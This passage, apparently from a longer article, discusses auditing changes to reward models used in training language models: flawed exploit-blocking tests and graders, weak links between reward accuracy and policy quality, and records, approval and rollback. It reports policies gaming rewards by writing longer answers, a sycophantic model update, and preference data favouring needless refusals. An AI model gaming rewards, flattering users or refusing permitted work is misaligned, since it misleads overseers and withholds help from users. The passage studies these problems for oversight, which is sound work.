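In the audit, a language model also wrote new tests to block the exploits, and each test was first run on the correct solution. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. Some imported a file from the wrong place, and others had the expected result backwards. A test that rejects everything also rejects the exploit, so a developer who checked only the exploit would count it as a successful repair. Training with such a test would penalise agents for correct work. Each test also needs to be run on the exploit. Of 61 tests that a model judge had approved and that could be checked by running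 them, 14 rejected the correct solution and 16 accepted both the solution and the exploit.

For scientific tasks, the audit used a test closer to counterfactual pairs. It corrupted correct results in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted them to the grader. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. One-shot attacks had broken none of these five, so the two methods find different faults.

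### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

After these checks, developers still don't know what a policy will learn from the new reward. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict this. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 existing answers, their scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. The correlation was much weaker when 17 reward models were used to train policies. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models produced worse policies because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's.

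In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

This is partly because not every ranking error affects training. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 2 on average, and the reward model gives a bad answer 1.5 and a good one 1. That counts as an error, but training will usually make the bad answer rarer anyway because it scores below average. If the bad answer scored 3, training would make it more common. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores these harmless errors, and it usually predicted the results better, though still not well.

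The researchers also found that a more accurate reward can train a policy less effectively. In one experiment, each answer had to follow two instructions, one of which the policy already followed much more often. When the policy received half a point for each instruction it followed, it sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both when it received a point only for following both.

Other studies point the same way:

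- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.
- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained with 17 reward models. An existing multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in their performance, while a new test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal.
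- *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for a score that also requires the judge's reasoning to be sound. The accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, though, and such a narrow range makes a low correlation likely.

The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). They trained language models to judge stories, either with written reasoning or with a verdict alone. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The larger model that rated the stories also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured story-writing models trained with similar judges. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

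Accuracy is therefore useful for identifying a badly damaged reward model, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two decent ones. Having the reward model choose among existing answers takes less compute than training a policy. For AllenAI's model, this test had already shown a sign of a problem with the edit, because a judge slightly preferred the unedited version's choices.

### Inspecting the trained policy

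A fair test is to train two policies from the same starting point on the same prompts, one with the old reward and one with the new. People or models that did not help create the reward then compare the answers. They should look for the original failure and its close variants, as well as needless refusals, changes in length and new habits of phrasing. Comparing high- and low-scoring outputs for the same task, as OpenAI did for creature words, can reveal habits that nobody thought to look for.

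The comparison should cover all of training, since faults can appear late. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy guided by a trained judge reached a rating of 803 but ended at 501, while the policy guided by an untrained judge ended at 542. Growing answer length during training can also be a sign of trouble. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that with a small reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while a reward model about ten times larger kept the length much more stable.

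A policy can behave well even when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The policy chooses A and seems perfect, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst option. A policy can also behave badly when the reward is right, because the training algorithm may have failed. It is therefore still useful to check the reward itself after training.

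### Records, authority and rollback

If a fault appears after release, the developers need to know which change caused it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022), an early proposal for tracking changes, recommends that each system have a document, updated throughout its life, that states what the system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, how they expect it to fail and what they have changed.

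Records of a change need to cover more than the reward model, because the result also depends on the written rules and their weights, the grader and its prompt, the preference data, the KL penalty and the reference policy. Small gaps in these records can make the checks invalid. In the audit of coding tasks, the repair process looked up exploits by their position in a results file. A later run had overwritten the file, so 19 of the 20 exploits in three of the repair runs were not the verified ones, and no error message appeared. Raychev and colleagues no longer have the exact settings for every run. The maximum answer length is 2,048 tokens in their original description but 1,500 in the surviving script.

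The record should also include who approved the change and why. The person who proposed the change has an interest in its success, so someone else should decide whether to approve it, after seeing both the failed and the successful checks. The approver also needs the power to delay a launch. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some expert testers had doubts, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch.

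Developers can turn each fault they fix into a regression test and run it on every later version to check that the fault hasn't returned. They also need a way to undo a change. Restoring the old reward is easy if they kept it, but that may not remove behavior the policy has already learned. The goblins, for example, continued after the reward that had encouraged them was removed. A full rollback therefore also requires the earlier policy and a list of the datasets that contain the faulty policy's outputs.

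Laboratories' disclosures in 2025 and 2026 fall well short of a reward report. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins identify the reward signals that contributed to each problem, but the company published them after users had noticed something wrong, and they don't show how many other reward changes it made. Meta's paper on its AI characters is closer to a running record, because it covers 15 successive versions, including one that failed. Anthropic's published constitution contains the principles the company wants Claude to follow, but doesn't give the numerical weight of each one.

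### What an outside auditor can read

A change to a written rule is the easiest to audit, because the auditor can compare the old and new text and object to the wording before any training. But the reward also depends on the grader, and a weak grader may give credit for answers that don't satisfy the rule. The auditor therefore also needs the grader, its prompt and some answers it has scored.

A change in how much a rule counts is a single number, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the other scores. OpenAI's hand-set weights barely affected the style of refusals until the researchers multiplied them all by ten. Changes to a reward model's internal parameters are much harder to interpret. A probe edit to an 8-billion-parameter model adds one list of 4,096 numbers, and retraining can alter all 8 billion parameters. An auditor can't learn much from reading either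 set of numbers and has to run the old and new models on the same answers.

Each pair in a dataset is in plain language, but an auditor could read every pair a developer added, agree with every label and still miss a pattern across them, such as refusals that win three times as often as they lose. To find it, the auditor needs the complete old and new datasets, the labelling instructions and counts of how often answers with each feature win. Even then, someone has to think of the right feature to count. Wang, Donoway and Murfet could read the weight of every pair, but they noticed the damage only because one of their tests included harmless requests.
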